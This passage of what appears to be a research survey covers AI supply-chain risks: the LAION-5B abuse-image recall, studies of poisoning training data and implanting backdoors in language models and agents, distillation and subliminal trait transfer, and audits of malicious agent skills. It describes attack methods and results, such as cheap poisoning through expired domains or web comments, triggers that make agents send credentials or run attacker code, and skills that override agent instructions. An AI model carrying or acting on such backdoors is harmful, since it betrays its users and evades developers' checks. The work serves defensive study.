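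The number of known ancestors a model has also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) followed the records of 3,988 language models on Hugging Face until no new links appeared, and found only 708 datasets. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) used a wider range of public documents and found 409 ancestors for a single model, Olmo 3 Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. These ancestors include models as well as datasets, and some are eight steps away. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super had 465 ancestors.

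Another model in the same survey, DR Tulu, had only 17 ancestors. The researchers warn that a poorly documented model will appear to have fewer ancestors, so a short list may mean only that the model's developers, or those of its ancestors, published less. Olmo's developers document their work unusually well, so a buyer who compared the two totals could wrongly conclude that Olmo was the riskier choice.

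### The recall of LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. Developers downloaded the images to train image generators. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Stable Diffusion and Midjourney among the generators that drew on LAION's data.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers at Stanford University found known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset in December 2023. Published counts differ because Fortune (2023) reports more than 3,200 suspected images, while LAION (2024) reports only the 1,008 links that Stanford had confirmed were still live.

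LAION withdrew the dataset and all the accessible derivatives it knew of on 19 December, the day the report came out. It asked everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspect material. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day earlier, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months.

A dataset like this is harder to repair than a package. A registry can announce the version number of a malicious release, but a public list of the illegal links would have helped people find the images. Child protection organisations instead gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse images. To find matches without opening any images, LAION compared these with hashes of the images in its own dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop attackers from poisoning the dataset by changing the image behind a link.

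LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound applies only to images the organisations already knew about, since this kind of matching cannot find new ones. LAION also removed links to private photos of Australian and Brazilian children, which Human Rights Watch (2024) had found in the dataset.

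The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. One version leaves out about 65 million of the original entries, and a stricter one leaves out about 176 million to remove most adult content. Because nearly all the missing entries are harmless, anyone with an old copy can delete every entry absent from the new version without learning which links were illegal. LAION could only urge people to do this, and it has not reported how many did.

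LAION's recall instructions cover copies of the dataset but not models trained on it, and correcting the list of links does not change a trained model's weights. In late August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of the generator, from its Hugging Face account, but this did not affect copies and derivatives that other people already held. To be sure of removing the images' influence, a developer would have had to retrain the model on clean data.

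It is uncertain how much influence the images had. The 1,008 confirmed links made up about 0.000017% of the dataset. Fortune reports that researchers had previously thought image generators produced abusive images of children by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children. A model trained without the illegal images might still be able to do that. Human Rights Watch says the ordinary photos can also enable models to create convincing clones of any child.

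Hugging Face would also have had trouble identifying the models to recall, because so few publishers name the datasets they used. Searching for models that list the dataset would have missed any whose publisher had left that field blank. Tracing derivatives through their parent models would have missed any that named neither the dataset nor the parent.

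## Experiments on what poisoned data and weights pass on

It is uncertain how much the illegal images in LAION-5B influenced the generators trained on it, but researchers who poison their own data or models can measure the effect by comparing the result with a clean version. A trigger is the word, phrase or other feature that sets off a backdoor. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of inputs containing a trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

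### Getting poisoned data into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do so. Many image datasets, such as LAION-5B, are lists of links, and some of the links lead to websites whose domain names have expired. Anyone who buys one of those names controls what later users of the dataset download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. For each of the ten datasets they studied, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02%.

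They warned the maintainers of all ten, and six added a check that compares each downloaded file with a stored hash. Like pinning a package, this check rejects files changed after the maintainer made the hash but accepts any that were already poisoned.

Language models learn mainly from the text of ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the copies through the text extraction and filtering used for Dolma 3, an open dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the replacement comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

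P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. The true number may be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways that don't show up in a saved page. It may also differ for other developers, who use different filters.

### The number of documents an attacker needs

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would mean that an attacker needs more documents to affect them.

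Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

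The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. A model normally trained on 20 tokens for each of its parameters. The poisoned share was therefore:

- At 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
- At 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model. If the larger model had also required 0.0035%, poisoning it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

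In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The figure of 250 may not apply to other attacks, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the documents were long. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them might have much less effect.

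General damage to a model also seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, while C and a are fitted to the results and vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. If C and a stay the same, an attacker needs twice as much poison to do the same damage when the dataset is twice as large. Large datasets may therefore give some protection against general damage, but little against a backdoor.

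### From poisoned text to a finished agent

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the steps that turn a newly trained model into a product. After pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer usually fine-tunes the model on example answers and then trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. In an early study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and preference training.

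Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied how poisoned pretraining data affects agents that run commands on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, and used only clean data afterwards. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

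When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest finished agent issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. A rare string of characters worked less well, triggering the command for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent. Attack success was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives its tasks. The backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so a test of the pretrained model alone could have missed most of the danger.

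In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is reasonable for a widely used agent, which gives an attacker many chances, but it is a poor guide to the risk in a single use. For example, if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93%.

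Hu and colleagues' main attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Making an agent take a particular action after clean training may therefore require far more than 250 documents.

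Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They poisoned pretraining data to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and compared the probabilities the model gave to praise of each company. With 0.1% poison, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

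The two studies may disagree because they tested different behaviours. Ordinary chat data could easily change how a model compares two companies, but it rarely relates to a trigger that the attacker chose. The amount of poison does not explain the disagreement, since Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount, while Graf and colleagues' larger models received more but kept less of its effect. Neither study trained a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain which trend would continue in the much larger models that companies sell.

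### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made poison stronger. One would normally expect clean data to dilute the poison or leave its effect unchanged.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete 19th-century name. Earlier research had found that training on such answers can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. With only these examples, the model did so in at most 10% of its replies to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while replies to other users rarely changed.

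They suggest that the model can't separate the name from the task using the poisoned examples alone, because every request for a bird comes from Michael. The clean examples provide a contrast, so the model learns to connect the old-fashioned style with his name.

Mixing in clean examples also increased a more worrying behaviour, harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. It did not rise under a normal instruction.

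A dataset can therefore seem harmless when a developer tests it alone, but produce a backdoor when another developer combines it with a second, clean dataset. This is especially a problem for datasets assembled from several sources, because the publisher of each part may have tested it honestly. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data did not produce it.

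### Fine-tuning a backdoored model

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model doesn't need to poison someone else's dataset, but the attack depends on how much of the backdoor remains after a developer trains the model for another purpose. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors could survive safety training and that larger models were more likely to keep them. Later results have been more mixed.

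Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three programming models. When a certain comment appeared in the code or task description, the model tried to send a file of credentials to the attacker. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples of agents at work reduced the rate from 100% of triggered inputs to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model.

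Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, leaving the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. The researchers used 100 triggered inputs, so each percentage point is one response. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That increase is only six responses, and the researchers do not know whether it would happen again.

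An attacker can also make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training to do this before handing them over. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was 76%, compared with 20% without this extra training.

The clean original of the largest model solved 33.7% of a set of real programming tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would probably suspect that something was wrong. The same comparison would not have exposed the smaller backdoored models, because their clean originals solved none of the tasks.

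Results in other experiments range from complete removal of the backdoor to strong persistence. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned compromised models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the backdoors persisted. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), about 40% of attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning on news classification, an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's, so an ordinary performance test would not have detected the backdoor.

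By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many cases of fine-tuning and found that the results ranged from erasing the backdoor to leaving it in place.

How an attacker implants a backdoor seems to explain some of this variation. Souly and colleagues made three versions of one backdoor that all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds during clean training. Fine-tuning a downloaded model will often weaken a backdoor, but the developer has no good way to predict by how much.

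### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers alone, or also from its logits, the scores it gives every possible next token. Anyone who has downloaded the teacher can calculate its logits.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably pass to students, but that an attacker could design one that did. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used a trigger of this kind with teachers that refused at least 99% of requests containing it. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused no more than 3% of such requests. Among students that learned from logits on ordinary instructions, one the same size as its 4-billion-parameter teacher refused 85.5%, and one half that size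 refused 56.5%. In another model family, the rates were 69% for a student of the teacher's size and 19% for a smaller one.

These students had seen no examples of the backdoor, and the figures are for the most effective of four triggers. Text can pass on much more if the trigger also appears in the student's training requests. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on 3,000 requests, 150 of which contained a trigger that made the teacher refuse. When the trigger came at the end of the request, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student refused 62% of triggered requests after learning from the teacher's text, and 95% after also learning from its logits.

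They also trained students on the same requests without a teacher, using human answers for the clean requests and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The Qwen student refused only about 10% of triggered requests. But students from two other families, with 1 billion parameters each, refused between 87% and 93%, almost as often as students with a teacher. These students had learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples. If a distilled model misbehaves, replacing its teacher may not solve the problem, because the fault may lie in the data.

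A student can also learn a different backdoor from the teacher's. Sumit and colleagues measured this by testing six other short strings and calculating selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

Students can respond to a trigger differently from their teachers, so a test designed around the teacher's behaviour could miss the student's. The Qwen teachers trained on triggers at the end refused almost any request that ended in an odd string, so their selectivity was only 0.005. Their students refused 95% of requests with the trigger and 44% with other strings, a selectivity of 0.51. When the trigger appeared at random positions, the Qwen students refused only 16% of triggered requests, no more than with other strings.

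### Traits in unrelated data

A student model can inherit a trait from its teacher even through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. They found this in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

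Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, the most common way to train an adapter. They found it strongest in adapters of medium rank (rank limits how much an adapter can change the model) and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard instruction used in training, but in 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

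Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. They adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for every rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and then declined. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. The effect is strongest in the small, cheap adapters that many developers use, but training all the weights can also pass on the preference if given far more data.

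Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this conclusion. It tested whether preferences for three animals transferred in both directions between Qwen and OLMo models, and the preference never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points in the six tests.

A larger set of comparisons suggests that a shared base matters a great deal but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models, many with 160 million parameters, that differed in their starting weights or training data. Each student was compared with students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When a Pythia teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median increase among those was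 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. One of these students still gained 61.1 points, so the risk between unrelated models is small but not zero.

Many derivatives on model hubs share a base model. If someone trains one of them on text written by another, a trait could pass between them even if the data contains no visible example of it. Traits such as a preference can also pass between model families through ordinary written answers, even after researchers remove direct references to them. However, Feng and colleagues report that people and language models could often find traces of the preference in those answers.

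Subliminal learning passes on some behaviours better than others. Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor barely passed through number lists, probably because the lists never included the trigger. Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 lists from a teacher told to answer in German, all written for a user called Michael. A student trained on these alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time, although no training example contained a German word. As with distillation through text, it mattered whether the trigger was in the student's data.

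Inflated test scores can also pass from a teacher to a student. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from GPQA, a science test, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while a clean teacher's answers produced no gain. When the student trained on number lists instead, its score reached 29.8%, but a clean teacher's lists raised it to 28.3%, so only 1.5 points of the gain came from the test questions. A buyer who chooses a model by its score could therefore be misled even if the model's developer never used the test.

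### Adapters, merging and compression

There is less evidence on the other ways of making a derivative. Adapters can carry a backdoor. Sumit and colleagues created their teachers by training adapters on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and the teachers refused at least 96% of requests containing the trigger. A user who loads such an adapter onto a clean base model adds the backdoor to it. A clean adapter added to a backdoored base model could weaken or hide the backdoor.

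None of these experiments merged or compressed a backdoored model, although developers routinely do both. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that third parties often compress open models by quantizing them and then republish them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites earlier work on backdoored adapters spreading through merges and repeated uploads. Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so there is no obvious reason it would remove a backdoor. The effect of merging is harder to predict because the other models' weights could dilute the backdoor.

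In the table, B stands for billion parameters and M for million. Unless it says otherwise, the percentages are attack success rates.

| Transformation | Model size | Implanted behaviour | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean agent tasks | 3B, 7B, 30B | Sending credentials to an attacker | 100% in each | 8%, 20%, 7% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning | 3B, 7B, 30B | Sending credentials to an attacker | 8%, 20%, 7% | 7%, 20%, 8% | Zhan and colleagues |
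| Clean preference training | 1.7B | Backdoor from earlier fine-tuning | Over 90% | Deactivated | *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* |
| All clean training after poisoned pretraining | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | Harmful command, file-path trigger | Low | 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% (at least once in 32 attempts) | Hu and colleagues |
| Clean fine-tuning after poisoned pretraining | 65M, 1.3B | Preference for one company | +18.6, +19.0 points | +7.4, +2.6 points | Graf and colleagues |
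| Distillation through text, no trigger examples | 1.7B to 0.6B, 4B to 2B | Refusal | 99%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Mansurov and colleagues |
| Distillation through logits, no trigger examples | 1.7B to 0.6B, 4B to 2B | Refusal | 99%, 100% | 19%, 56.5% | Mansurov and colleagues |
| Distillation through text and logits, trigger at the end of 5% of requests | 3B to 0.5B | Refusal | 99.5% | 95% | Sumit and colleagues |
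| The same, with the trigger at random positions | 3B to 0.5B | Refusal | 96.3% | 16.1% | Sumit and colleagues |
| Training on number lists from the same model | 160M | Favourite animal | No added preference | +35.3 points (median of the 97% above all comparison students) | Tang and colleagues |
| Training on number lists from a model with different starting weights and data order | 160M | Favourite animal | No added preference | +0.8 points (median of the 19% above all comparison students) | Tang and colleagues |
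| Merging or compression | None | None | Not tested | Not tested | None of these studies |

### Longer chains and real attackers

None of these experiments follows a behaviour through two derivatives made by different developers. Zhan and colleagues tested fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and Hu and colleagues tested three stages after pretraining, but in each case one developer carried out every stage. The distillation experiments stop at the first student. This gap matters because about a fifth of the Hugging Face models with a recorded parent also have a recorded grandparent.

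Multiplying the results of single steps would not fill this gap, because the effect of a step varies. Fine-tuning left a fifth of a backdoor's success rate in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. If every developer's training did the same, 4% of the original rate would remain after two developers and 0.8% after three. But reinforcement learning did not reduce the rate in that model, and some of Sumit and colleagues' student models responded to the trigger more precisely than their teachers. A backdoor could also disappear in one derivative and survive in another from the same parent.

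Attackers in these experiments often had more control than a real supplier would. Zhan and colleagues' attacker chose all the model's weights, as anyone who publishes a malicious model can. That attacker couldn't see the developer's training data but knew what kind of task the model would do and which agent program would run it. The supplier of a general-purpose model might know neither. Sumit and colleagues' attacker could also add triggers to some of the requests that the student's developer collected, which a supplier of weights normally couldn't do. The compromised models in *Malice in Agentland* were trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned.

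The subliminal learning experiments gave the teacher unusual influence. Their students often trained only on the teacher's numbers, and Feng and colleagues report the learning rate that passed on each preference most strongly. A real developer would choose settings to suit the task and would probably mix in other data, although Clarke and colleagues' results mean that mixing does not always protect the student.

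The attackers in the pretraining experiments knew less about the developer's methods, but their poison was certain to enter the training data because Souly et al. and Hu et al. put the poisoned documents there directly. By contrast, Graf et al. estimated that only about one in 750 poisoning attempts through web comments would succeed.

A real attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. Zhan and colleagues did this themselves for every test that used the trigger. Hu and colleagues used a file path as the trigger, which could avoid this step because a user's own request might happen to contain such a path. They tested it with invented paths and requests, so they could not measure how often that would happen in ordinary use.

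## Surveys of agent skills and tool servers

Agents read the text of skills and tool descriptions in ordinary use, so an attacker who writes that text does not need to get a trigger into the model's input. Skills also bring in packages, services and other skills that they rarely declare. Researchers have reconstructed these dependencies from the skills' text and have run thousands of skills to find out which are malicious.

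### Recovering dependencies from prose

Jia and colleagues wrote a program to search skills for packages, other skills and outside services that they depend on. The main difficulty is telling dependencies from passing mentions, since a skill may name a package only as an example. The program accepts an installation command as proof of a dependency. If the text merely mentions a package, the program looks up the name in the package registry and records a dependency only if it finds an exact match and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. Because many skills share names, the program also compares repositories and file paths when it matches skills. It keeps uncertain matches as notes and leaves them out of the dependency graph.

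The program then repeats the search for each skill it has found and looks up each package's dependencies. It stops when it reaches a skill it has already visited, because skills that refer to each other would otherwise make it loop forever. It does not inspect outside services, so the results omit any software that a tool server runs.

To test the program, two researchers labelled the dependencies of 500 skills by hand. The program found 98% of these dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct. On another 100 skills, with chains three to five levels deep, it found 93%, and 98% of those it reported were correct. Tools that list software components did much worse, since they detect only packages. The program is accurate enough to establish general patterns, but a mistake about a popular skill's dependencies would reappear in the graph of every skill that depends on it.

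### What 1.43 million skills depend on

On 6 June 2026, SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skills on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills. Jia and colleagues managed to download 1,434,046 of them.

| Direct dependency | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| Package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| Outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
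| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

Only 1.40% of the skills had a metadata field that could declare dependencies, such as "dependencies" or "requires". Even if all these fields were complete, they would cover fewer than 4% of the skills that have dependencies. Almost every skill had a name and a description, which an agent uses to decide when to load it, but only 20.12% listed a version and only 11.25% listed a licence.

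In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) found no "dependencies" field in 549 public skills. At a rate of 1.40%, one would expect about eight skills to have one, but the sample came from only two repositories and they looked for only that field name.

Skill names are a poor substitute for dependency declarations. In Jia and colleagues' data, 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill, and 99.31% of the shared names belonged to skills with different contents. On npm a name belongs to one package, but a skill's instruction to use "the code review skill" could refer to any of several. The agent may use whichever one is installed.

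Reuse is also very concentrated. Jia and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every component has the same number of dependents and approaches 1 if a few have nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 for npm. The 20 most reused skills received 14.12% of all links between skills. A malicious change to one of them might not reach all its dependents, because people often share skills as copies.

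### One skill and its 1,754 packages

The web-design skill with 1,754 inherited packages, windows-95-web-designer, is the most extreme case. It names only three other skills, but those name others, and the whole graph contains 1,938 components, including 184 skills and services. Its amplification is therefore:

(1,938 − 3) / 3 = 645

Someone who read only this skill's file would find three of the 1,938 components. Jia and colleagues inspected several skills with high amplification and found that they often coordinate the work, delegating it and its details to a few named skills.

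The median amplification was much lower, at 0.5, so a typical skill with dependencies inherits half as many components as it names. However, 1% of these skills had an amplification of 130.5 or more. The total of 1,754 packages may include some that an agent would never install, because the researchers counted optional dependencies.

Even so, skills often inherit packages from other skills. About 72% of skills' dependencies on npm packages, and 73% of those on PyPI packages, came through another skill. For example, 1,495 skills directly require rimraf, an npm package for deleting files, and another 5,160 inherit it. That is about 3.5 inheriting skills for each one that requires it directly, although the paper's text gives the ratio as more than four.

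Jia and colleagues also report circular dependencies for 30.41% of "root skills with dependencies". This must mean skills that depend on other skills, since there are only 127,891 of those, which is less than 30.41% of all 524,802 skills with dependencies. Their largest example is a set of 140 skills about bitcoin custody that refer to one another. A reviewer may have to read all 140 before approving one of them. But an agent may not follow every reference, because such skills often cover different stages of the same work.

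### Exposure through other skills

Jia and colleagues then searched the graphs for known threats and suspicious patterns. For each, they counted all the skills that reached it and those that did so only through a dependency.

| What the skill can reach | Skills | Only through a dependency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill that public reports call malicious | 194 | 26 | 13.40% |
| Text or code that matches a pattern for running downloaded code | 6,097 | 3,888 | 63.77% |
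| Text that matches a pattern for overriding the agent's instructions | 1,413 | 913 | 64.61% |
| Text or code that matches a pattern for sending out credentials | 1,189 | 812 | 68.29% |
| The axios package | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98.01% |
| A tool server with a reported flaw or malicious code | 29 | 27 | 93.10% |

The percentages are easy to misread because each has a different base. The paper's text states that about 13.40% of skills inherit a reported malicious skill, which would be about 192,000 skills across the whole collection. However, the table shows that this percentage is 26 out of 194, and 26 skills are about one in 55,000 of the whole collection.

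The pattern matches are much more numerous but are weaker evidence. Jia and colleagues call them audit signals rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. A skill that downloads a trusted installer can match the same pattern as one that downloads malware. The matches still suggest that a reviewer who reads only the skill will miss most of the passages worth checking.

The axios row also counts exposure to the package, not to an attack. npm had removed the malicious versions of axios more than two months before the researchers collected the skills. Another attack remains a risk because the installation instructions they inspected did not specify a version.

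Their firmest finding, though a small one, is that a different public repository held copies of clawhub1, a skill already reported as malicious, and other skills there could still depend on them. They told the repository's developers. There is no evidence showing whether anyone ran the copies.

### Confirmed malicious skills

Researchers usually have to run a skill to establish that it is malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 98,380 skills collected from two registries in January 2026. The researchers searched the skills' text and scripts for suspicious patterns, then ran each of the 4,287 resulting candidates in an isolated environment with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools,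 such as password managers and security testing programs.

The researchers call 157 a lower bound. They later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 1.9% were missed attacks, which implies about 80 among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code or instructions that had not activated during the 60-second test. The paper does not establish how many of these were malicious. If one in ten were, the true total would be more than three times 157.

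One attacker produced 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills from templates that imitated well-known brands, so the number of malicious skills does not reliably indicate the number of attackers.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate harmful techniques in the 157 skills. They found 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions, and only 8.5% in scripts. The most common technique was to download and run outside code, which a few lines in SKILL.md can tell an agent to do. Only 209 of the 632 were classed as manipulating the agent's instructions or context, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md worked in other ways. A scanner that reads only script files would miss these, but one that also looks for commands in the prose could find some of them.

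Other surveys give different rates:

- *MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. Its researchers confirmed 400 by hand, or about 0.27% of the collection.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found 83 malicious skills in a random sample of 17,022 from SkillsMP, or 0.49%.
- Unit 42, a threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites a report by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed for the agent OpenClaw carried malicious payloads in the first weeks after OpenClaw's release.

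The 17% figure comes from a short period when attackers were uploading large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's official registry. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later collected 703 from ClawHub and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 on ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review every skill they had flagged. They also counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name, so totals for ClawHub depend heavily on how such copies are counted.

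The difference between 0.16% and 0.49% is probably also partly due to method. Chen and colleagues studied fewer skills and held a multi-turn conversation with each one they tested, which gave malicious behaviour more chances to appear. All these rates are far below the 26.1% of skills that an earlier scan by Liu and others marked as potentially risky, but that scan could not separate deliberate attacks from careless programming.

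### Leaked credentials and surviving copies

Careless programming can also put a skill's users at risk. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 17,022 skills for credential leaks and found them in 520, or 3.1%. Developers' mistakes caused the leaks in 437 of these.

The most common mistake was printing an access key, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 accidental issues. Programmers often print data while debugging, and some skills print keys this way. This is harmless in much ordinary software, but agent programs pass printed output to the language model, so the key becomes part of the conversation and somebody who can question the agent may be able to extract it. Most leaks could be recognised only by reading the instructions together with the code, because sending a password somewhere may be part of the skill's stated purpose.

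Corrections to a repository do not reach existing copies of it. Developers had removed secrets from 107 repositories, but the secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies. Chen and colleagues also traced one piece of malicious code to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. The owner of a leaked key can make every copy useless by revoking it, but nobody can revoke a malicious instruction, and a search for the original skill's name would miss most of the copies.

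### Cloned skills that turned malicious

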